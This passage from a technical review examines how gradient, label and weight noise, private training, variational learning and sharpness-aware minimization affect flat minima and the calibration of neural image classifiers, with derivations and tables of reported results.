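The approximation, which holds when $\eta h$ is small, does not include the curvature. A sharper minimum has steeper walls, but it also keeps the weight closer to the bottom, and the two effects cancel. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, derive the same result for quadratic losses with many weights.

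The cancellation fails if the noise variance grows with the curvature. With $s^2 = ch$, the excess loss is about $\eta c h/4$, which is proportional to $h$. The following figures use a learning rate of 0.01 and $c = 1$:

| Quantity | Curvature 1 | Curvature 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the minimum, noise variance 1 | 0.071 | 0.023 |
| Excess loss, noise variance 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 |
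| Excess loss, noise variance equal to curvature | 0.0025 | 0.026 |

### Why uniform noise favours flat minima only weakly

Gradient noise with the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction raises the loss by the same amount in flat and sharp minima, so it favours flat ones only because they are wider. For small learning rates $\eta$, the time the weights spend near each point is proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, where $L$ is the loss and $T = \eta s^2/2$ acts as a temperature. With a single weight and two equally deep minima of curvature 1 and 10, the weight would spend $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long in the flatter one. With many weights these ratios multiply and can become very large. But they apply only once the weights have crossed between the minima many times, and a training run may be far too short for that.

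Large networks often have connected valleys of minima, which training can follow without crossing a barrier. Take the loss $\tfrac12 h(u)x^2$, where $x$ measures the distance from the valley floor and $u$ the position along it. Noise in $x$ keeps the weights slightly up the walls, and there the gradient also has a part that points along the valley, towards lower curvature. Averaging this push over the noise gives the same drift as adding a penalty to the loss:

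- Noise of constant variance acts like the penalty $\tfrac{\eta s^2}{4}\ln h$.
- Noise with variance $ch$ acts like the penalty $\tfrac{\eta c}{4}h$.

Reducing the curvature from 100 to 10 lowers the logarithmic penalty by as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.1, whereas the first reduction lowers the linear penalty a hundred times as much as the second. Uniform noise also moves the weights back and forth along the valley floor, which obscures the drift towards flatter regions. Noise aligned with the curvature doesn't move them along the floor, because the floor has no curvature, so the drift can build up undisturbed.

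### Mini-batch noise and curvature

Mini-batch noise belongs somewhere between these cases, and its relation to curvature turns out to depend on calibration. Consider two-class pictures to which a network gives confidence $p$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit difference has size $1-p$ if the label agrees with the prediction and $p$ if it does not. If a share $p$ of the labels agree, the average square is

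$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This equals the curvature in the logits, so if the network is calibrated on its training images, the noise in the logits has the same size as the curvature.

Once a network fits all its training images, the average squared gradient falls to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct label. At a confidence of 0.99, this is 0.0001, while the curvature is 0.0099. Mini-batch noise therefore fades much faster than the curvature, and most of the pressure towards flatter minima fades with it.

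Thomas and colleagues compare the matrix that describes gradient noise with the one that describes curvature. The two are equal when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Otherwise they can differ a lot, even if the loss is low, because a few labels to which the model gave a tiny probability can dominate the difference. In the deep networks they trained, the two matrices differed in scale but were closely aligned. Dropout noise is also larger in sharp directions, so Gaussian noise is the only kind discussed so far that is not.

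### Randomly flipped labels

Noise in the labels keeps the gradient noisy after the network has fitted its training images. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, first analyse squared error, with a random $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ added to each target anew at every step. Near a perfect fit, the covariance of this noise is proportional to the Hessian $H$. Training then behaves as if it were minimizing $L + \lambda R$, where

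$$R = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\text{trace}\,\ln\!\left(I - \frac{\eta}{2}H\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

and $B$ is the batch size. For small learning rates $R$ is about a quarter of the trace of $H$, which is the linear penalty from the valley example. It rises more steeply as a curvature approaches $2/\eta$, the stability limit of gradient descent. At 95% of that limit, the penalty is about three times its linear approximation. Momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, strengthens the effect, and at the common setting of 0.9 it makes $\lambda$ ten times larger.

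Damian and colleagues extend the result to two-class problems in which each label flips with probability $r$ at every step. The average loss is then a smoothed loss, lowest at a logit difference of $\ln\frac{1-r}{r}$. For $r = 0.1$, this difference is 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9. At the minimum, the curvature in the logits and the variance of the noise both equal $r(1-r)$.

Training can lower the curvature here only by making the logits less sensitive to changes in the weights. It can't do so by inflating the logits, because the average loss keeps the confidence on training images at $1-r$. As with label smoothing, that confidence may not match the accuracy on new images.

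The theorem assumes that the network's outputs are smooth functions of the weights, which strictly rules out rectifiers. It also requires a learning rate below the stability limit, a small $\lambda$, and a starting point close to a solution that fits the data almost perfectly. Under these conditions, the weights at some step come near an approximate stationary point of the penalized loss, which need not be the flattest solution. For other kinds of noise, Damian and colleagues prove only a local version, and only if the Hessian bounds the noise covariance. Uniform Gaussian noise violates this condition in every direction where the loss has no curvature. They also construct an example in which mini-batch noise makes training cycle forever.

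In one set of experiments, a ResNet-18 was trained from two sets of starting weights that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly but generalized badly, with test accuracies of 76% and 48%. Training with 20% of labels flipped at random raised the first network to the accuracy of ordinary SGD and the second to within one percentage point of it. The trace of the Hessian fell as accuracy rose.

However, flipping labels also changes the average loss, so the starting points were no longer minima of that loss. Some of the improvement may come from the softer targets rather than the noise. Training on smoothed labels without random flips would separate the two effects.

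### Private training

Few studies have directly measured how adding Gaussian noise to the gradient affects calibration in convolutional classifiers. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared it with other types of noise in *Navigating Noise*, and noted that earlier calibration studies had mostly covered label smoothing and methods that alter the images. Researchers have studied differentially private training in more detail, but it also clips the gradients.

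Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect the result. If $M$ is the training procedure and $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one example, then for every set $S$ of possible results

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. The usual method, DP-SGD, first clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to length $C$ if it is longer. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, and divides by the batch size.

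Clipping each picture's gradient can make a network overconfident even without added noise. Suppose a group of pictures looks identical to a two-class network, and 80% of them belong to the first class. If the features have length 1 and the network gives the first class probability $p$, the gradient has length $1-p$ for each majority picture and $p$ for each minority picture. Without clipping, the gradients cancel when $0.8(1-p) = 0.2p$, so $p = 0.8$ and the network is calibrated. Clipping at $C = 0.1$ limits each minority gradient to length 0.1, so the gradients cancel when $0.8(1-p) = 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, which gives $p = 0.975$.

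Clipping weakens the large gradients from confident mistakes, which normally limit the model's confidence. The added noise has mean zero, so it does not directly change the balance between gradients that raise confidence and gradients that lower it.

### Separating clipping from noise

Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, kept the noise the same and changed the clipping. Their "global" version multiplies all gradients by one common factor and discards any that exceed a large limit. The gradients that remain keep their relative sizes, so confident mistakes keep their full weight. Bu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks from scratch:

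| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 61.3% | 0.139 | 0.008 |
| Private, usual clipping | 47.6% | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Private, global clipping | 43.5% | 0.033 | 0.005 |

The noise was the same in both cases, but privately trained networks were much worse calibrated than ordinarily trained ones in one case and better calibrated in the other. The noise therefore can't be causing the private networks' overconfidence here.

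These results don't show that noise improves calibration. On CIFAR-10 the common factor was 0.02, which has the same effect on the gradients as a learning rate fifty times smaller. The globally clipped network may have learned too slowly to become confident, which would also explain its lower accuracy. The ECE of 0.200 reported for the network with the usual clipping is also doubtful. Bu and colleagues mention a confidence of 75.3% for this network, and if that is its average confidence, its ECE must be at least 0.277.

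Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, also attribute the miscalibration to clipping. In a logistic regression on artificial data, they raised the clipping threshold from 0.1 to 10 while holding $\varepsilon$ at 8. Calibration improved substantially and accuracy hardly changed. The same change helped only slightly when they fine-tuned a language model. Training with noise but no clipping gave a low ECE and higher accuracy, but lost the privacy guarantee.

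These ablations did not use images, but another of their findings fits the clipping explanation. A privately trained language model was about as badly calibrated on its training data as on new data. Overfitting would have made calibration worse on new data, whereas a gradient biased by clipping distorts confidence on both.

The amount of noise still affects calibration when gradients are clipped. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) varied the noise in DP-SGD on MNIST, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.5 to 2 to 8, ECE fell from 0.034 to 0.027 to 0.023, and accuracy rose from 94.0% to 96.5% to 97.5%. If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have been about 97.4% at the noisiest setting and 99.8% at the least noisy one. More noise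 would then have lowered accuracy more than confidence, widening the gap between them.

Their own method adjusts the clipping threshold during training. It reduced the ECE by 0.003 to 0.004 at each setting, not much more than the variation between runs.

### Repairing private networks

The simplest remedy is again temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data, trained the network on the rest with DP-SGD, and used DP-SGD again to fit the temperature on the held-out part. Because no example appears in both parts, the second step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. They also tried Platt scaling, which applies a matrix and an offset to the logits instead of a single temperature.

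For images, they trained only a final linear layer on features from a pretrained network. SUN397 contains photographs of scenes and Food101 photographs of dishes. The ECEs at $\varepsilon = 8$ were as follows:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SUN397 | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 0.079 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| DP-SGD | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.154 |
| DP-SGD, global clipping | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.102 |
| DP-SGD, private temperature | 0.022 | 0.076 | 0.054 |
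| DP-SGD, private Platt scaling | 0.012 | 0.104 | 0.055 |

Private temperature scaling gave better calibration than global clipping on all three datasets. On two of them, the rescaled private network was also better calibrated than the ordinary network, which had not been rescaled. Fitting the temperature without privacy gave almost identical results, so the noise had little effect on the fitted temperature. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point because the network had less data to train on.

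Platt scaling was less reliable than temperature scaling. On SUN397 with the stricter privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 3$, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.281 to 0.018, while Platt scaling left it at 0.283. Platt scaling fits a full matrix, which has more than 150,000 entries for 397 classes, and that is probably too many to fit under heavy noise.

Scaling with a single temperature works well, which means that much of the damage to calibration is general overconfidence. It is less clear whether this works as well when many devices train a shared network without pooling their data. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) describes calibration in private training of this kind as mostly unexplored.

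### One noisy run or many samples

Langevin sampling could improve calibration by averaging predictions over many settings of the weights, which lowers confidence where the samples disagree. For example, if two samples give an image logit differences of 4 and −1 between two classes, their probabilities for the first class are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. The final weights of a single run don't provide this benefit because they are only one sample.

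*Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* (2021) uses the averaging version, storing 100 or 1,000 sets of weights from a private run, which takes a lot of memory for a large network. It also proves that private Langevin training is the same procedure as DP-SGD with one particular amount of noise, so if the settings match, any advantage over DP-SGD must come from the averaging. This weakens Bu and colleagues' suggestion that global clipping gives good calibration because it resembles Langevin sampling, since that resemblance does not by itself involve averaging over sets of weights.

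Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics*, tested a single run without averaging. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ECE was 0.0210 with DP-SGD, 0.0044 with their Langevin method and 0.0020 without privacy. On chest X-rays of children at $\varepsilon = 6$, it was 0.179 with DP-SGD, 0.083 with their method and 0.053 without privacy. The two private methods had nearly the same accuracy.

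The improvement is large, but the Bayesian interpretation does not explain it. The method also reduces the learning rate over time and adds some noise to each gradient before clipping, a step earlier work proposed to counter the bias from clipping. Knolle and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Their printed algorithm also multiplies the final noise by the learning rate, so the noise shrinks faster than Langevin sampling requires.

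Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their image experiments at $\varepsilon = 8$, the Langevin method had a higher ECE than DP-SGD on all three datasets: 0.133 against 0.090 on CIFAR-10, 0.195 against 0.130 on SUN397 and 0.242 against 0.154 on Food101. But they used settings that Knolle and colleagues suggested for other data, and the Langevin method's accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower than DP-SGD's, so poor tuning may account for much of the difference.

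## Random noise added to the weights

At each step, the training program shifts every weight by a random amount, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and uses it to update the original weights. The same shift changes the loss and its gradient more where the loss curves sharply, so the effect of this noise depends on curvature, unlike that of Gaussian noise added directly to the gradient.

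### The average loss under weight noise

Let $\epsilon$ be a list of independent Gaussian numbers, one per weight, each with mean zero and variance $s^2$. To second order, the loss at the shifted weights is

$$L(\theta+\epsilon) \approx L(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\,\epsilon_i + \frac12 \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\epsilon_i\epsilon_j$$

As in the calculation for dropout, averaging removes the linear term and the products of different entries. The average of $\epsilon_i^2$ is $s^2$, so

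$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\epsilon)] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\text{trace}(H)$$

Training with small weight noise therefore amounts to adding a penalty on the trace of the Hessian.

We can check the formula on the earlier two-weight network, $f(x) = b\max(0, ax)$. Its trace is 2 at $a = b = 1$ and 100.01 at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$. With $s = 0.1$, the formula predicts that noise raises the loss by 0.0100 at the first point and 0.5000 at the second. The exact average increases are 0.0101 and 0.5001.

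The two versions make identical predictions, but the noise raises the loss of the unbalanced one fifty times as much. Training with noise of a fixed size can therefore reduce this increase just by rebalancing the layers, which flattens the minimum without affecting calibration.

### Where the expansion fails

The expansion uses only the curvature at one point, so it fails when the noise moves the weights to where the curvature is different. For example, if a two-class classifier's logit difference for an image equals a single weight, currently 6, its confidence is 0.998 and its loss is 0.0025.

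| Noise $s$ | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.062 |

With $s = 3$, the noise makes the weight negative in 2.3% of draws, which makes the prediction wrong. Those draws account for about half of the average loss, but they are barely reflected in the curvature at a weight of 6.

A logit in a real network depends on many weights, so small noise on each weight can change it as much as noise of 3 on a single weight. If the logit has a derivative of 1 with respect to each of 10,000 weights, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 on each weight changes the logit with a standard deviation of 3.

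Noise of a fixed size also doesn't stop the logits from growing. Doubling the weight in the example to 12 cuts the average loss at $s = 3$ from 0.064 to 0.0005, because the noise then rarely reverses the prediction. So inflating the logits, one of the two ways to lower curvature, also protects the network against fixed noise. If the noise grows with the weight, from 3 to 6, the average loss rises slightly to 0.067, which removes the incentive to inflate the logits.

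### Fixed noise and DropConnect

The simplest variant keeps the noise strength $s$ constant throughout training. Ferianc and colleagues use this variant, choosing $s$ by a search and adding noise to every layer except the last.

DropConnect, which Wan and colleagues introduced in 2013, sets randomly chosen weights to zero instead. Dropout removes an activation and with it everything that the activation feeds into, while DropConnect removes single connections. If it drops each weight with probability $q$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-q)$, the calculation for dropout carries over and gives the penalty

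$$\frac12\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \theta_i^2 H_{ii}$$

Here the noise is proportional to the weight. The sum is 2 for both versions of the two-weight network, so rebalancing the layers no longer helps. But the expansion is less reliable for DropConnect, because removing a large weight is not a small shift.

### Shrinking and perturbing

Another variant disturbs the weights only now and then, and leaves the disturbance in place. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, proposed it for networks that receive new training data in instalments. Continuing from the old weights gave worse test accuracy than starting afresh, even though both networks fitted the training data equally well. Their remedy is to shrink the old weights and add noise before each new round:

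$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Shrinking the weights lowers confidence. In a ReLU network without biases or normalization, multiplying the weights of all $D$ layers by $\lambda$ multiplies the logits by $\lambda^D$. With three layers, two classes and $\lambda = 0.4$, a logit difference of 6 becomes 0.38, and confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.59 while the predicted class stays the same. Training then resumes on the ordinary loss, which doesn't penalize curvature or confidence, so the logits can grow again.

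Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to test whether partly resetting the weights during training helps on a fixed dataset. Without any other regularization, shrinking the weights and adding noise raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 88.8%. With well-tuned data augmentation, weight decay and learning rate schedule, accuracy was 94.7% with this method and 95.0% without it. The method remained useful when some of the training labels were wrong. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether the method improves calibration.

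### A second route to flatter minima

The trace penalty depends on the noise variance but not on how many random shifts the program averages at each step, though that number also matters in experiments. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, using the full training set for each gradient. Weight noise lowered the top Hessian eigenvalue and raised test accuracy in all three. In the fully connected network, the eigenvalue was lower with larger noise and with fewer shifts per step.

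Ghosh and colleagues start their explanation from the stability limit of gradient descent, $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Without noise, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$ tends to rise during training until it hovers around this limit. Near a minimum, shifting the weights by $\epsilon$ changes the gradient by $H\epsilon$, so weight noise with variance $s^2$ produces gradient noise with covariance $s^2H^2$, divided by the number of shifts. The variance of the gradient noise grows with the square of the curvature, and this noise makes training unstable in sharp directions before the curvature reaches $2/\eta$. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the stability limit is below $2/\eta$ for a quadratic loss, and they find that the top eigenvalue in real networks stays close to this lower limit.

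The comparison across the three architectures used squared error, so growing confidence can't explain its lower eigenvalues. It is therefore better evidence of real flattening than most results under cross-entropy.

### Training for large perturbations

Analog chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory device, which saves energy but introduces errors into the weights. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) studied how to train classifiers that stay accurate under such errors.

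They worked mainly with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and repeated parts of the study with larger image sets and other convolutional networks. The noise strength $\sigma$ ranged from 0 to 0.08 in training and from 0 to 0.07 in testing. They scaled the noise in each filter to the filter's largest weight, so that larger weights would not reduce the noise's relative effect. (The printed formula scales the variance by the largest weight, but keeping the noise a fixed fraction of the weights requires scaling the standard deviation.) For comparison, they trained networks with SAM, whose worst-case perturbation has length $\rho$.

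| Training | Accuracy, no test noise | Test noise 0.02 | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| Random, $\sigma = 0.02$ | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| Random, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| Random, $\sigma = 0.08$ | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.2$ | 81.2% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
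| SAM, $\rho = 0.3$ | 80.3% | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.9% |

Training with random weight noise slightly lowered accuracy on undisturbed weights and greatly raised it on disturbed ones. Jacobson and colleagues argue that training noise should exceed the noise expected in use. At a test noise of 0.07, accuracy was 61.4% after training with 0.08 and 59.4% after training with 0.07, but at a test noise of 0.02, stronger training noise improved accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Raising the noise gradually during training helped more, bringing accuracy at a test noise of 0.07 to 65.3%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Jacobson and colleagues kept the epoch with the best noisy test accuracy for each network.

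They also plotted the loss around several of the CIFAR-100 networks, on both the training and the test images. More random noise gave visibly flatter training minima, and the minimum for $\sigma = 0.05$ was flatter than that of any SAM network they plotted. On the test images, however, two of the three SAM networks, those with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.3$, had a flatter loss than the network trained with random noise.

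Late in training, test sharpness rose while training sharpness fell. Calibration concerns predictions on new images, so this is a reason to doubt that flatness on the training images guarantees it. The plots cover only two directions in weight space and were compared by eye, but accuracy measurements support the same point. On Tiny-ImageNet with noise of 0.05, the network trained with $\sigma = 0.08$ had lower training accuracy than the one trained with $\sigma = 0.02$ (68.5% against 72.9%) but much higher test accuracy (54.3% against 43.7%).

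All the CIFAR-100 networks also used label smoothing of 0.1, so extreme logits probably don't explain the flat training minima. Jacobson and colleagues studied accuracy, not calibration.

### Learning how much noise each weight gets

Variational training treats the amount of noise as something to learn. Each weight has a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and training minimizes the average loss under this noise plus a term that measures how far the distribution of the weights is from a broad prior. For a weight with curvature $h$, the parts that depend on $\sigma$ are approximately

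$$\frac{N}{2}(h+\delta)\,\sigma^2 - \ln\sigma$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $\delta$ is the strength of weight decay. The squared term is the trace penalty again, plus a contribution from the prior. The logarithm keeps the noise from shrinking to zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(h+\delta)}}$$

With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.0002$, a weight with curvature 0.01 gets noise of 0.044 and a weight with curvature 1 gets 0.0045.

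This approach long had a reputation for failing in large networks. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) made it practical with an optimizer called IVON. At each step, IVON draws one set of weights $\theta$ from the current distribution, which has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and computes the gradient $g$ there. It estimates the curvature of the loss along each weight as $g(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$ and averages this over many steps. The average is positive if the gradient tends to rise with the weight, and it sets both the step size and the amount of noise. A ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with IVON, the same as with SGD.

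After training, an engineer can use the mean weights, which takes one pass per image, or draw many sets of weights and average their probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested both on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using 64 draws for the average:

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
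| IVON, averaged predictions | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

The mean weights had better accuracy and NLL than SGD, but the difference in ECE was 0.003, well within the variation between SGD runs. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from averaging.

### Flatness or averaging

If weight noise improved calibration by leading training to flat minima, the mean weights should benefit, since they sit at the centre of the region that training flattened. The ECEs on smaller image sets don't show this consistently:

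| Pictures and network | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |

In four of the five cases, the mean weights were about as badly calibrated as SGD or worse, and averaging removed most of the error. The exception is the last row, where the mean weights alone cut the ECE by more than two thirds. Shen and colleagues suspect that flat minima explain part of IVON's advantage, but they don't test this by relating curvature to calibration. They also tuned the training settings on a single small network and reused them for all five cases, so better tuning might improve SGD's results too.

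*Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) includes a separate comparison of SGD and IVON on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The ECE was 0.022 with SGD, 0.018 with IVON's mean weights and 0.013 with averaging. The order is the same as on ImageNet, but the differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

As with Langevin sampling, averaging lowers confidence where the sampled weights disagree. Suppose two pictures both have a logit difference of 4, or a confidence of 0.98. If weight noise moves the first picture's logit difference by 0.5, its average probability stays at 0.98. If it moves the second picture's by 2, the average falls to 0.93. A single temperature would give both pictures the same confidence. Flatness affects the correction because the curvature determines how much noise each weight gets, but the correction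 happens only when the predictions are averaged. Monte Carlo dropout works the same way. In a test by Shen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it matched IVON's ECE of 0.008 but had a higher NLL (0.242 against 0.219).

### Averaging against a single temperature

Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, reused the ImageNet networks that Shen and colleagues had trained with IVON and added the missing comparison with temperature scaling. They also trained Vision Transformers with IVON on CIFAR. Their method, CVP, replaces sampling with a single forward pass that computes a mean and a variance for every activation. It takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass and uses held-out images to fit a scaling factor for the variance at key layers.

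| Measure | Mean weights | Mean weights, scaled | Four draws | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ImageNet | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| NLL, ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| ECE, CIFAR-100 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| NLL, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| ECE, CIFAR-10 | 0.069 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| NLL, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

On ImageNet, scaling the mean weights' outputs with a single temperature gave slightly better calibration than averaging four draws, and better than the ECE of 0.022 that Shen and colleagues reported for 64 draws. More draws don't necessarily improve calibration, since the ECE was 0.012 with only two. Each added draw tends to raise accuracy and lower confidence, so an average over many may be underconfident, although the 64-draw figure comes from a different evaluation.

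Averaging helped most on CIFAR-100. Averaging over four draws gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling and ranked the predictions better. With the error rate limited to 1%, the network could classify 56.0% of the images, compared with 52.8% for the mean weights and 51.9% after temperature scaling. CVP reached 56.9%. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures all lay between 23.0% and 23.8%, so averaging gave no such advantage there.

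## Sharpness-aware minimization

At every training step, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) estimates the direction in weight space that raises the loss most, a direction that random weight noise rarely takes. It shifts the weights that way, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to improve accuracy. Other researchers then reported that it also lowers calibration error, which makes SAM a direct test of whether seeking flat minima improves calibration.

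### The two steps

Foret and colleagues look for weights $\theta$ at which even the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ is low. The quantity to minimize is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

An exact search for the worst shift $\delta$ would take too long, so they approximate the loss near $\theta$ by a straight line, $L(\theta) + g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient at $\theta$. The line rises most when $\delta$ points along $g$ and has the full length $\rho$, and the rise is then $\rho\|g\|$. Each training step therefore has two parts:

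$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta)$$

The program moves the weights uphill to $\tilde\theta$, computes the gradient there on the same batch, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

The linear approximation contains no curvature, but near a minimum the gradient tends to be largest in the sharp directions. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 along one weight and 1 along another, and both weights are 0.01 away from the minimum. The gradient is then 100 times larger along the sharp direction, so a shift of length 0.05 along the gradient is almost entirely in that direction and raises the loss from 0.005 to 0.180. A shift of the same length along the flat direction would raise it only to 0.007.

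SAM's default radius, $\rho = 0.05$, is the length of the whole shift in the weights. Spread over 10 million weights, it changes a typical weight by less than 0.00002, whereas random weight noise must be far larger to have a visible effect. *Improving Multi-task Learning via Seeking Task-based Flat Regions* (Phan, Tran and colleagues, 2023) shows that SAM's update approximately follows the gradient of $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$, so SAM also penalizes steep slopes.

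In a wide residual network, SAM reduced the test error from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100, even though Foret and colleagues allowed the network trained without SAM twice as many passes over the data. The shift depends on $\theta$, so the exact gradient has an extra term, which they dropped to save time. Putting it back made the results worse in an initial experiment, which doesn't fit the idea of minimizing the worst nearby loss.

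### Early reports of better calibration

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020), in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*, found the same worst-case loss independently. Their algorithm can take several small uphill steps instead of one. To explain why it favours flat minima, they model each minimum as an upside-down bell curve of depth $A$, below a plateau at height $C$. The lowest worst-case loss around that minimum is

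$$C - A\,e^{-\rho^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the bell in its narrowest direction. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, a minimum of depth 1 and width 0.05 has an ordinary loss of 0 but a worst-case loss of 0.39. A shallower one of depth 0.9 and width 0.1 has an ordinary loss of 0.1 and a worst-case loss of 0.21, so training on the worst case prefers it. The model does not involve confidence, and inflated logits can also widen a minimum.

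In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (2022), Möllenhoff and Khan connect SAM with variational training. They replace the average loss under weight noise in the variational objective with a convex lower bound and show that SAM's solutions also minimize the resulting objective, with $\rho$ acting as the noise's standard deviation. This connection led them to a Bayesian version of SAM that also estimates each weight's uncertainty.

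Tan and colleagues credit both papers with noticing SAM's effect on calibration, and Morosini and colleagues group SAM with methods that limit the growth or fragility of margins. Phan and colleagues made a similar claim for networks with several tasks. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify two small images in each picture. Adding SAM spread the predicted probabilities more evenly, giving them higher entropy, on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. High entropy is not the same as good calibration, though, since a network that gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy.

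### The entropy argument

Tan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference, offer a theory of why SAM reduces overconfidence. It starts from a single training image. Let $p$ be the probability of its true class at the current weights and $\tilde p$ the probability at the shifted weights. By Taylor's theorem, the loss at the shifted weights is

$$\ell(\tilde\theta) = \ell(\theta) + \rho\|g\| + \tfrac12\rho^2 c$$

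where $c$ is the curvature along the shift at some point on the way. If the smallest Hessian eigenvalue stays above $-\|g\|/\rho$ along the whole path, the last term can cancel at most half of the rise, and the loss goes up by at least $\rho\|g\|/2$. The loss is $-\ln p$, so

$$\tilde p \le e^{-\rho\|g\|/2}\,p$$

From this they derive a lower bound on SAM's loss:

$$\ell(\tilde\theta) \ge \ell(\theta) - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}$$

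Here $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the binary entropy, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1. The right-hand side is a lower bound on SAM's loss that rewards entropy at the current weights. Tan and colleagues argue that because $\lambda > 1$, the reward for $H(p)$ outweighs the penalty on $H(\tilde p)$, so lowering SAM's loss discourages extreme probabilities.

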